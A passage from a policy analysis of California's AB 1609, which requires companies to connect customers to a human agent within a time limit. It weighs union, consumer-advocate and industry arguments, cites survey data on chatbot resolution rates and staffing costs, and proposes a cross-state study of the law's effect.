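District 9 of the Communications Workers of America sponsored AB 1609, and nearly all its supporters were labor organisations. In a joint argument to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the unions described customers who lose hours of work trying to rearrange an appointment or check on medication, and calls that end without a solution after a long hold. The sponsor also told the Assembly's privacy committee that using AI without protections could displace workers.

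The unions' members would gain from a law that makes companies employ more people, so there is reason to look for evidence from other sources. The Assembly's privacy committee cites an Ipsos paper in which only 35% of respondents said chatbots solved their problems effectively and 85% said they usually needed a human. New York's proposal relies on a 2023 Gartner survey, which is more informative because it separates problems by type. Brinsa reports that customers who used a chatbot got 58% of returns and cancellations resolved, but only 17% of billing disputes. Both surveys mostly predate today's AI agents, which can do more. Still, such a wide gap suggests that the right to a person matters most when a company already has the customer's money.

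Consumer advocates make a similar case for borrowers. Protect Borrowers' *NYC Proposes Rule Banning AI Chatbot Abuses* (2026) notes that the city cited the group's research with a Columbia Law School centre. TechEquity, a group that campaigns on technology and the economy, argued for AB 1609 on the principle that people deserve human support "when it matters". The law is broader, since it gives the same 15 minutes to a customer with a stolen card and one asking about a shop's opening hours.

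The strongest argument for a mandate is that competition does little to preserve customers' access to a person. A minimum standard for all companies would also protect those that already provide good support from rivals that save money by not doing so.

It is less certain whether 15 minutes is a useful minimum. The California Senate Judiciary Committee quotes a company's survey of 594 consumers, in which 81% said they would rather wait at least a minute for a person than talk to an AI assistant immediately. But only 16% of those would wait 11 minutes or longer, or about 13% of everyone surveyed. Someone who is owed $500 will probably wait longer than they would predict in a survey. For smaller problems, a company could comply with the law and still have most people who ask for a person give up before reaching one.

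### The case against

The Reason Foundation objected that a five-minute limit did not allow for ordinary fluctuations in demand, one of the main reasons companies use chatbots. The California Chamber of Commerce added in June that companies might have to staff for peak demand at all times.

This was a good objection to the original bill, but it is much weaker against the final law. Suppose a company's agents can serve 200 customers an hour over a ten-hour day. In each of eight hours, 150 people ask for an agent, and in each of the other two, 300 do. The day's total of 1,800 is within the team's capacity of 2,000, but each busy hour brings 100 people too many. With a five-minute limit and no appointments, the company would need 50% more agents in those two hours. Under the final law, it can offer the 200 surplus customers appointments in the quieter hours, which have room for 400.

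The chamber wanted 48 hours for callbacks but got one business day. A company whose demand doubles for a week, such as an airline in a snowstorm, can't catch up that fast and would have to rely on the good faith standard or the exception for emergencies.

In its letter, the chamber predicts significant expense that customers would ultimately bear, but it gives no figure. A company with $500 million in revenue that spends the median 0.7% of it on support has a support budget of $3.5 million. Raising that by 30% would cost about $1 million, or 0.2% of revenue. Companies with thin margins and many callers would pay proportionally more, and those that already answer within 15 minutes would pay almost nothing.

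InternetWorks, a group of online companies, warned that time limits push agents to hurry. AB 1609 limits only the wait, so an agent may spend 40 minutes on a hard case. But a manager with a full queue can meet the limit by shortening calls instead of hiring, and the law would not prevent that. The chamber's point about triage is also fair. A bank should answer a customer whose account is being emptied before one with a question about fees, and a single limit for both gives it no reason to. The bank can still help the first customer sooner by giving the second an appointment.

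Other objections apply to a stricter law than the one that passed. InternetWorks said that offering a chatbot to a few users could create obligations towards everyone, including users of free services, and so drive companies back to static help pages. The June text it was criticising already excluded free services. It also covered large companies whether or not they used a chatbot, so dropping the chatbot wouldn't release them from the duty.

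The complaint about vagueness has held up better. The chamber got clearer rules on whose address counts and on power cuts, but no answer on what a single violation is or which employees count. It also failed to remove the words "designed and intended" from the good faith standard, and it expects those words to cause disputes about a company's motives. Some of this vagueness comes from the flexibility industry asked for, since a good faith effort is harder to predict than a fixed five minutes.

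The Reason Foundation would replace time limits with a standard based on whether customers get their problems resolved, by a person or by software. This is attractive because it would reward a company whose AI agent pays a refund in 30 seconds and penalise one that promptly connects customers to a person who can't help them. But companies would need an accurate way to measure resolution. A law that adopted some vendors' billing definitions would count a problem as resolved when the customer gave up. New York's 72-hour figure is a modest step towards a better measure.

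### Results so far

There is little enforcement to report so far. AB 1609 hasn't taken effect, New York's rule isn't final, and Spanish companies are at the end of the year they were given to adapt. AB 578 has been in force for eleven months, but no public body seems to have published penalties under it or figures on whether more customers reach a person.

AB 1609 will be unusually easy to study because whether it applies depends on the customer's account address. A national retailer could legally connect Californians within 15 minutes and leave everyone else waiting as long as before. Researchers could contact the same companies about the same problems from accounts in California and Nevada, before and after 1 January. If waits fell only for the Californian accounts, the law would be the likely cause. If they fell in both states, companies may have found it simpler to improve service for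 everyone, but researchers would then need to compare them with smaller companies, which the law doesn't cover. They should also record whether the person who answered could settle the problem, since a company under pressure to answer faster may use staff who can't.
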